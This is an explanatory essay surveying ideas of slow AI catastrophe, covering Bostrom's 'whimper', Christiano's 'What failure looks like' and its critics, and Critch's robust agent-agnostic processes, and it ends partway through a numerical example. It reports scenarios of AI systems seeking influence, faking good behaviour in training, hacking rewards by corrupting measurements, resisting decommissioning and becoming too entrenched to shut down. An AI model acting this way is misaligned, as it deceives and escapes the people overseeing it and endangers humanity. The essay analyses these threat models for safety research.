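# Four names for slow AI catastrophe: the "whimper", agent-agnostic processes, accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

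## What separates a decisive AI catastrophe from a slow one

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how AI could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity. For a long time, most of them imagined a machine far more capable than people taking control of the world in one abrupt move. Since 2019, several authors have described a slower catastrophe, in which people gradually lose control of the future without any machine seizing it. They have given it four names, which may not all refer to the same thing.

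In one scenario, a company builds a system that plans and invents far better than any person, and gives it a harmless task, such as making paperclips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example. People might switch the system off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and they use metal and energy that could go into making more. So the system moves against them, and within days nobody can stop it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the paperclip story to illustrate what she calls the "decisive" view of AI catastrophe.

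In the second sketch, firms buy AI because it does the work more cheaply, and each purchase makes sense. Over the years, wages shrink as a share of income, so sellers care less about what households want. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to please their citizens. Output rises throughout. By the time people want to change course, they no longer have the money or political influence to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument behind this sketch.

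### The basic terms

Both sketches end in an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A loss that humanity could recover from doesn't qualify. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, put a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years in a lesser category because humanity could eventually recover from it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws a similar line for AI. It uses "strict" loss of control for harm from which recovery is impossible, and "bounded" loss of control for milder cases. By the same reasoning, a comfortable future can be an existential catastrophe if the people in it have permanently lost the power to improve it.

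A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, as the paperclip machine does. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its user wants, though it may fail. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes systems that don't try to follow their operators' instructions or values from systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes. In the second sketch, every machine may be both intent-aligned and competent, but societal alignment breaks down. Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, a state or a culture produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for both machines and societies, so "misaligned" in their writing can describe either.

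A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if many powerful actors compete. The first sketch ends in a unipolar world, while the second stays multipolar throughout.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may not determine how quickly a catastrophe unfolds. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks a rapid catastrophe into a chain of steps that starts with superhuman intelligence, then sufficient knowledge, then control over something dangerous. A step is fast if it takes minutes to a couple of weeks and slow if it takes months to years. The whole chain can be fast if a dangerous device already exists and little authorisation is needed to use it, or if all the leverage is digital. But if the system must invent something physical, it has to wait for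 real-world tests, so the fast route fails even after a fast takeoff, however intelligent the system is. A slow takeoff can also lead to a fast catastrophe, since a system that took ten years to become dangerous could still act in a week.

### Must the catastrophe be a single event?

The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is much older than the four names. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these disasters into four classes, whose names come partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater capacities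 than ours. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have completely or almost completely disappeared.

In Bostrom's scheme, a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is a bang, and one that takes over and carries out faulty goals is a shriek. Machine intelligence also plays a part in the whimper that worried him most, but the reasoning there is quite different.

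Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly wherever resources are available, so they could evolve far faster than biological organisms. Nothing guarantees that the most profitable activities will be the ones we value. If they aren't, agents that spend part of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" would fall behind agents that don't. Without near-perfect enforcement of property rights, the hobbyists could decline until they die out. With it, they would still hold a shrinking share of a growing total, and whether that counts as a whimper depends on how much potential is lost.

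A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but any society that didn't would outgrow the ones that did. Bostrom concludes that the only escape may be a "singleton", a world with one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. That agent might be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Bostrom offered this as a suggestive narrative, not a proof, and concluded only that a whimper may follow if no singleton forms and competition does not happen to favour what we value. Still, the argument contains much that later authors would rediscover. Bostrom's scenario involves no villain or malfunction, and he distinguishes a loss of share from a loss of livelihood. A single dominant power, the danger in the first sketch, becomes a possible remedy in the second. A whimper might take very long to play out, but Bostrom thought near-term choices could settle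 whether it happens, since such competition may be impossible to halt once it has started.

Under the 2002 definition, a whimper can happen only after a posthuman civilisation has arisen. If ordinary people slowly lost control of an automated economy before then, the catastrophe would fit better under crunches. Bostrom later dropped the four classes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts disasters by where they leave humanity in relation to technological maturity, and none of its classes is defined by suddenness. It lists harmful competition in "a large ecology of machine intelligences" as one cause of "ephemeral realization", a brief good period that is bound to decay.

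In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord explains the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. None of these has to happen quickly. But in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and expressly excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. Kasirzadeh reads the passage as endorsing the conventional view that AI catastrophes are sudden and cataclysmic.

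Ord allows for much quieter catastrophes than that reading suggests, and Michael Aird collects examples in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis. Ord writes that our actions on climate change might all but lock in a disaster that arrives after this century, and that this could still make ours the time of the catastrophe. When estimating the chance of a catastrophe with delayed effects, Ord dates it to the "point of no return". Ord also counts a future in which civilisation stays stuck at its present level, if our potential greatly exceeds that level. Ord's typology of dystopias, as summarised on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, divides them by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. This also leaves room for a quiet catastrophe, because a world that nobody wants and nobody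 can leave does not require a conqueror.

Ord's decisive event is best understood as the crossing of a threshold. Ord insists that there is a threshold, but the approach to it may be long and the crossing may go unnoticed.

Is even that necessary? The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and takes it as relatively clear that an existential catastrophe is a type of event. One of her candidate definitions nevertheless leaves room for an event of any length. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier and a later time if

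E₁ − E₂ > α (E₁ − E₀)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the expected value of the future at the earlier and later times, calculated from objective chances rather than anyone's beliefs. E₀ is the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so the bracket measures everything humanity stands to lose. The fraction α must be large. Greaves mentions 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

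Suppose α is one half, and some process removes two percent of the original value every year for thirty years. No single year's loss comes near the threshold, but the total loss of sixty percent exceeds it. On this definition, the slow sketch describes an existential catastrophe, and anyone who also requires one decisive moment would have to argue for that extra condition.

Greaves also describes a case in which most people don't know that the catastrophe has happened. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI that makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else rationally continues to hope for a successful revolt. Greaves is inclined to date the catastrophe to the takeover rather than to any later discovery. The case is not an example of a slow catastrophe, because it is unipolar and begins with a seizure of power. But it shows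 that people may not learn that they have missed their last chance to act until long afterward, if they learn it at all.

### Harm without a culprit

In February 2019, a little before the first of the four accounts, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named a kind of harm that can occur when nobody attacks and nothing malfunctions. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that comes from the situation in which people act and from the incentives that technology creates there.

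Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Structure also influences technology. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

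Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a test, which is to ask whether the danger would fall if one person or one machine behaved differently. It may fall a great deal for misuse and accidents, but it often stays about the same for structural risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Structural risk is a broader idea than slow catastrophe, though, because the term describes what causes the damage, not how long it takes. Another of their examples is AI that helps one nuclear power locate another's missiles and submarines, which gives even defensively minded states a reason to escalate first in a crisis. That danger is structural, but it could end in a war that lasts only hours.

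### Four names and a test for sameness

In 2019 Paul Christiano described "going out with a whimper", a scenario in which optimisation for proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, gradually takes control of society's direction. In 2021 Andrew Critch described robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to run to completion whichever agents carry out the steps. In 2024 Kasirzadeh proposed accumulative existential risk, the hypothesis that many smaller AI harms weaken society until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues proposed the thesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing them.

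Two of these names can apply to the same future without meaning the same thing. Critch's term refers to a kind of process, Kasirzadeh's to a pattern over time, and "disempowerment" to a condition in which people end up. Even so, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in one class of gradual scenarios, while granting that members of the class differ. A footnote in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls one structural idea "essentially the same" as Critch's, which may be right.

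Three questions allow a fairer comparison of these accounts. Does the account require misaligned AI agents, or would the catastrophe still happen if AI systems did what their users wanted? How fast is the decline? At what point does it become irreversible, whether or not anyone notices?

Two names describe the same phenomenon if they agree on four things: its cause, its course, its end and the remedy that would prevent it. A shared end is weak evidence by itself. An asteroid and a superintelligence could both cause extinction, but a rocket with a nuclear warhead is useful only against the asteroid. The remedy is often the most informative of the four, because comparing remedies exposes differences in cause that a loose description hides. For example, reliable intent alignment would stop the paperclip machine but would not by itself stop firms from replacing their workers.

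*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines two accounts of slow catastrophe in its entry on "gradual or accumulative loss of control", which obscures the difference between them. The definition is close to Kasirzadeh's, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers catastrophe. The scenario comes from work on gradual disempowerment and has no critical event. AI displaces human labour, people lose their autonomy, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. The paper proposes managing the integration of AI into society and ensuring that people's needs are met. This is a sensible response to the scenario, but someone who expected a sudden shock would also want backup systems and a plan for power grid failure.

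## Christiano's "going out with a whimper" (2019)

Like Bostrom, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote of a "whimper", but he meant a decline that could begin in ordinary companies, police departments and parliaments. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells a story in two parts. In the first, "going out with a whimper", society gets very good at achieving what it can measure and gradually loses control of everything else. In the second, "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden collapse. Christiano presents these as the most important problems to expect if nobody solves intent alignment, and adds that none of the concerns is new.

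### How measurable goals come to steer society

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will persuade him. Neither method is much use to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows the friend which advice was good. The friend has to understand the question, and data can only refine that understanding.

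*What failure looks like* lists several goals that divide in the same way. Raising people's reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live well, and making someone feel less uncertain is easier than making them better informed. People have always found the measurable version of each goal easier to achieve. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep the ones that score best. This helps most where a score is available, so institutions that already favour what they can count have even more reason to do so.

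Policing is one of Christiano's examples, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a city has 100 crimes a year and victims report 80 of them. The police want less crime, but all they can count is reports:

reports = crimes × share of crimes reported

In a city with 100 crimes, 80% of which are reported, police receive 80 reports. Patrols that prevent 10 crimes reduce that number to 72 if victims still report 80% of the rest. Longer forms and rude desk officers prevent no crimes, but they discourage enough victims from reporting to cut reports by a quarter, to 60. A system that searches for the lowest number of reports will choose the forms, even though the city still has 100 crimes.

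A human police chief could do the same, but a chief considers a handful of options, and the mayor probably knows most of them. A system that searches through thousands will find more ways to lower the share of crimes reported, including some that nobody has thought to forbid. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a trick that is easier than preventing crime.

Christiano expects the same to happen across society. Profit is the measure of how well companies serve consumers, but eventually companies make most of their profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors grow rich on paper, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers persuade them that they have succeeded when they haven't. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while citizens lose the ability to tell what the problems are.

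For a while, people notice these failures and fix them. The mayor of the invented city could commission an anonymous survey of victims, which would expose the trick with the forms. The next search would then have to lower two numbers, which it could do by preventing crime or by convincing victims that what happened to them wasn't a crime. Each fix requires somebody to understand how the last measure failed. As the systems grow more complex, this becomes too hard for people, so they use AI for the fixes as well and judge them by whether the numbers improve. The repair process is then also optimized for a proxy, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" work against large-scale reform.

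The argument depends heavily on this step. Without it, the story would be a series of scandals, each followed by a correction, which is roughly how societies have always dealt with bad measures. But Christiano gives it only a few sentences, and much of the later criticism is about whether people would really lose the ability to make repairs.

If they do, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The public vaguely senses trouble and backs reforms that don't fix the problem. A state that slows AI down falls behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since incomes really do rise for a while and the forces at work resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. Human reasoning slowly loses influence over where society goes. By the time our descendants spread to other stars, present human values are one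 of many forces, and not an especially strong one.

### The "bang"

In the second part of the story, training produces AI systems that seek influence, even if nobody gives them a goal that calls for power. Developers search through vast numbers of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keep those that perform well. A policy that aims to gain influence will also perform well, because good performance leads people to trust a system and use it more widely. In a later comment, Christiano gave the example of a policy whose very long-run goal is paperclips. It could reason that a good training score would help it reach that goal, and so training would keep it.

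Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

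Such systems would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Overseers can catch an influence-seeker only if they understand something it doesn't. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the overseers must be AI systems too, and they may also seek influence.

At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when officials try to decommission it. People deal with these small failures, and if they handle them well, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile, society becomes so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first few failures. These make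 the disturbance worse, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and frightened people add to the damage. The cascade resembles the collapse in Kasirzadeh's later account, but in Christiano's, influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and are too sophisticated for anyone to remove. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and it isn't carried out.

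In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned what motive AI systems would have for causing the collapse. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. The world couldn't easily recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, he wrote, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that such failures don't need close coordination, and pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords in the same period. Dai thought today's leaders hold back because most of them would gain little from a coup. Ngo granted that systems as powerful as countries could fairly easily bring about a catastrophe together, but doubted that systems as powerful as companies could.

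Ngo returned to the post later and found the cascade too vague to shape any expectations. Christiano doesn't specify whether AI would need control of armies for the damage to be permanent, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough, and Ngo gave the scenario a lower probability as a result. The complaint is fair, because Christiano is much more specific about how influence-seekers could survive training than about how they would win.

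### What the two parts share

The whimper and the bang can overlap. In *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking systems gain strength in the world of corrupted proxies, and their success quickly makes that world much worse. Christiano also sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. An automated company that steals from its customers may be maximising profit as instructed or using profit as a means to something else, and the customers couldn't tell which.

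Both parts involve misaligned agents. The police system in the invented city is trying to reduce reports of crime, while the mayor wants it to reduce crime itself. Readers often take the whimper to be about narrow, passive tools, such as a social media feed that maximises clicks. Christiano rejected that reading in 2021, in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a critique by Ngo (2021). "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency," he wrote. Ngo asked whether the systems in the first part also understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals, and Christiano answered yes. The trial and error is done by people, who choose systems by their results because they don't understand how the systems work. Christiano thought the Facebook newsfeed of the time steered society towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers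 the world towards toast.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, had pointed out a related misreading in 2019. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he argued that Christiano's phrasing leads readers to believe that no robot armies seize control in these scenarios, and cited a Vox article as an example. Shulman wrote that AI systems with badly aligned goals would end up in control of military force, and that people could not take back what they had lost even if united.

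Christiano agreed that robot armies matter in the bang, but he didn't think they were a short-term concern in the whimper. He thought developers could probably train a system to avoid killing people by rewarding actions that it predicts will lead to videos people find acceptable. When things have gone wrong in the whimper, the videos still look fine because the problems involve facts too complicated for the viewers to understand. Shulman objected that Christiano had written about AI that tampers with the cameras. Christiano replied that he had been describing the unsolved problem. He expected people to solve enough of it to prevent the most blatant failures for some time, since most plans to corrupt a sensor pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise.

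However, Christiano expected the loss of control to come shortly before an explosion of technological growth, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy of a whole star) in 2050, it's not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. In that sense, he conceded, the first part of the post "is misleading". He had concentrated on the earlier period because it was the last time people could have done anything. So the whimper is gradual in that no single step is decisive, but the whole process might take only a few years.

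Shulman doubted that a world could stay in the middle of Christiano's story for long. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as click-maximising manipulation. If they can no longer do that, they will soon lose nearly everything else. Another participant pointed out that a partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, so the plan works best if people can check its solutions. This is the problem of repairs again, and people who can check the solutions are not yet in the situation Christiano describes.

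### Objections from history

Organisations have always chased easy targets, and people have usually kept the damage within limits. In the same 2019 discussion, Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI should make this worse, since a general intelligence ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano answered that machine learning largely refers to techniques that try many things and do more of what works. He agreed that AI need not work this way, but said he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that civilisation already seemed to have lost most of its ability to pursue goals that can't be measured quickly, and that much of this had happened before machine learning.

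A critique from December 2019 argued that people generally apply a new method too widely, notice where it solves the wrong problem, and stop. Its example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best mix of things under a set of constraints, in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. The critique also raised the questions of why nobody could yet see the decline, given how much machine learning was already in use, and why the line between measurable and unmeasurable goals should matter more than, say, the line between tasks with large datasets and tasks without them.

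The Dantzig story is a good argument against the early stages of the whimper but a poor one against the later stages. Dantzig could read the menu before dinner, and 500 gallons of vinegar was obviously too much. An AI that acts on its own may do harm before anyone reviews its plan, and Christiano is worried about errors that look like successes. Defenders also replied that Christiano's scenario applies only when AI runs most of the economy, for which there is no close precedent. That reply makes it harder to find evidence for or against the scenario.

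### Objections from economics

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agency failures. In the principal-agent problem, a principal pays an agent for work the principal can't fully observe. An agent who knows more than the principal can often extract an "agency rent", payment above the minimum needed to get the job done. In typical models these rents are modest. Hanson took Christiano to mean that rents would grow with the abilities of AI until people were catastrophically worse off for having hired it.

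Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), replied that agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. The economic models show small losses because they assume that courts or rivals will punish abuse, which nobody can count on with powerful AI.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said it didn't, because humans have so far been the only superpower and AI systems that earn ordinary rents would become a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people own everything in an economy worth 100, and it grows to 1,000 while AI systems acquire 70% of it through rents, people end up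 with 300. They are three times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100% to 30%.

The main loss therefore comes after the job is done, when AI systems use what they have earned. Models of agency do not cover this, and Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature provides little evidence for or against the story. They also found that the literature rarely covers agents more capable than their principals. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's.

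Hanson complained in the comments that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his position. He had said only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He also thought it too easy to dismiss economic models because their results depend on their assumptions, since the same is true of any theory. Wei Dai objected that AI agents competing for work should bid against each other until no rent is left. Carlier and Davidson accepted the point and changed their wording to say that AI agents "could" earn rents, which an earlier version had treated as inevitable.

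Christiano and Hanson agree that AI systems would get rich from these rents, so the size of the rents matters. Developers can copy an AI cheaply, which should increase competition and lower rents, but complex work that nobody can monitor should raise them. Economists had barely begun to model this in 2020. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to agents built on language models, using systems that secretly pursue their own goals as its case study.

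Christiano's answer avoids Hanson's objection, but it makes the whimper milder than his own examples suggest. Extortion, theft and coercion by the police don't sound like the experience of people who are getting better off. Carlier and Davidson admit in a footnote that the original post seemed to predict a decline in absolute terms and that Hanson's interpretation was reasonable. In the same footnote, they report that the researcher Ben Garfinkel is doubtful, because people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, and life has kept improving. This counts against a decline in living standards, but it has little bearing on a loss of influence to something that isn't human.

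### Ngo's critique and the question of generalisation

Ngo thought that such an exceptional claim needed exceptional evidence, and that so far it had only half a blog post and one follow-up by another author. Ngo argued that an AI would need to plan about as well as a person to suppress complaints for years despite human opposition, but that a system that general should also be able to learn a vague goal like "reduce crime". Ngo also doubted that anyone would be under much pressure to hand over power. Voters barely look at legislation, the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller dangers. Rivalry between states would probably depend on a few key technologies and wouldn't require them to remake society. Ngo also questioned why millions of optimisers with different simple goals would all push in the same direction,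 when they might mostly cancel each other out.

Christiano replied that he was not assuming any increase in competition. He argued that if measurable goals become easier to achieve relative to other goals, the people and firms that pursue them will control a growing share of resources. He also argued that the great benefits of AI would not resolve the concern, because AI systems would share in them and the long-run question was who had more influence.

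The disagreement then narrowed to what a system trained on tasks that take days would aim at in tasks that take years. Ngo distinguished training feedback from checks on a system already in use. Training feedback has to be easy to collect, because developers need so much of it. Checks on a system in use can take far more time and effort, and whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that has learned to score well on training feedback has had no practice in evading these longer checks. In the invented city, the police AI might have trained on weekly report counts, and a ten-year study would still reveal the true level of crime.

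This is probably the best reason to think that people could go on making repairs. But the protection lasts only as long as the expensive measure stays out of training, and Christiano expected developers to design training so that systems would do well on it. He thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic. He saw the cheap and expensive measures as the same kind of thing, and what people really want as something different that they can't define cleanly.

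They also disagreed about which goal a system would naturally pick up. Ngo argued that an AI trained in conversation with people will form its goals around their instructions, because those are what it observes. Christiano answered that the goal "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" fits the training at least as well and leads to the whimper. Neither had an experiment that could settle this. By the end Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument, and Christiano said that his story was probably unrealistic in a number of ways.

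### Later versions and the remedy

Ngo also asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that change might accelerate so much that serious investment would come only five to ten years before the explosion of growth. People who then tried to replace the systems they had deployed might fail, or might no longer be able to see that anything was wrong. He allowed that the whimper could become abrupt, unless people were too disorganised even to put up a fight, which he thought might be the most likely way to fail. In a later clarification, which a reader quotes under *What failure looks like*, he describes catastrophic versions of the whimper as a form of "misaligned power-seeking" and says that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. In 2021 he wrote a more concrete version, "Another (outer) alignment failure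 story".

In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the two parts become two routes to AI takeover. Christiano (2023) imagines a world in which AI systems run factories, write most code and monitor one another. Because few people understand the details, developers train each system on the results of its decisions. One route to takeover is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to serve some other goal. The other is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by corrupting the measurement. When people catch and punish a small cheat, the system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will find out, and Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. In the extreme case, AI systems collectively disempower humanity so that nobody can go back and lower their scores. The pursuit of a proxy then ends in a seizure of power,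 so this scenario is much less like the "whimper" of 2019.

All these versions imply the same remedy, intent alignment. Better statistics, tighter rules and less dependence on automation might delay the problem, but Christiano expects people to need AI to maintain these measures. He wants a way to train AI so that good behaviour on things people can measure carries over to things they can't. Developers can't train for this directly or easily test for it, because a system that optimises only for high ratings will look just as good. In 2021 he put the chance of getting a helpful kind of generalisation, if people really try, at no less than 25% or 50% and no more than 50% or 75%. He had already said in 2019 that his median expectation was success.

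An aligned system in the invented city would tell the mayor that the long forms don't reduce crime. But if the mayor faces an election and cares only about the figures, the system might help design the forms.

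## Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes (2021)

Voters could get rid of a mayor who cares only about the figures, but the next mayor would also have an election to win, and the forms might stay. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI could destroy humanity through problems of this kind, which persist even when the people or machines involved change. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Some of the stories take years and others go much faster, but Critch wants readers to concentrate on the type of process, which can run at any speed.

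### Robustness and agent-agnosticism

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process among many agents that tends to finish no matter which of them carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route and the people at the back follow, but who is at the front and who is at the back may change several times on the way.

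A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, and vice versa. A mountain guide may get a party to the summit in any weather, but if nobody else knows the way, the climb depends on the guide. A minute's silence doesn't depend on who takes part, but any one person can ruin it.

Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. He suspects something similar is true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and could even be harder than changing the structure of society.

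If a process is robust, it probably has a control loop, which corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. On the walk, the straggler sees the gap and speeds up. In a market, a company that works more slowly or at higher cost than its rivals loses business until it copies them or closes. Nobody has to intend the result. Critch says one could describe a RAAP as an agent made up of other agents, but he advises against this because he thinks it would confuse more than it would help.

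Critch traces these processes to the rules under which agents deal with each other. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Sociologists use the word "field" for, roughly, a social arena in which the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains how people behave. In Critch's terms, "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs". Suppose a city always awards building contracts to the lowest bidder. This rule is the mechanism, and it creates a field in which builders watch each other's prices and worry about every expense. Spending on safety then tends to fall, whichever builders are in business. If the city also scored bids on safety, the same builders might behave differently.

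Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments as tkgilbert, explained that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. To understand such a case, he would ask whether there are monopolies or unions and whether an industry is likely to capture its regulators, since a particular firm's actions aren't a sufficient explanation.

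### The production web

Critch's main example begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their job, including some of the work of settling staff conflicts. Companies that make little use of the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive.

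The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they start to trade with one another. Some supply materials, land, construction and utilities, while others have robots that can build almost anything. Together they form a production web, which can run without outside input. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with machines, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

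For a while, people get plenty of goods at very low prices. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are little help, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

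Critch then retells the story with different agents doing different things. In version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. The first product is a coding assistant, which some companies use to build negotiating software. Software that replaces managers comes later. In version 1c, management is again automated first, but some banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers. Governments also do more in this version, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

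All three versions move from less automation to more, from human control to machine control, and finally to extinction. Critch attributes this to a control loop, the competitive pressure to produce. It favours automated management whether or not engineers have already lost their jobs, and automated payments whether banks adapt or companies bypass them. If he is right, one could predict the general direction of events without knowing which company will take which step. A fourth version, in which software-run organisations build the web much faster, ends the same way.

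Critch wrote all the versions, so their common ending illustrates the concept but isn't evidence that the real economy would behave this way. The versions change who acts and when, but competition is always strong enough to win. Real companies can stay inefficient for years if they have loyal customers or state support. Governments also forbid some profitable trades. Almost every country bans kidney sales, and although a black market persists, competition between countries hasn't led to a general repeal. Version 1c has the best answer to this objection, because a country that bans automated companies might fall behind its neighbours in wealth and power, which doesn't happen when a country bans kidney sales.

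### A toy example of robustness

With some invented numbers, it's easier to see what robustness depends on. Suppose ten firms each produce 10% of an industry's output. Nine of them automate completely, and the tenth refuses on principle. Its products cost more, so it loses half its market share to the others every year:

share after t years = 10% × (½)ᵗ

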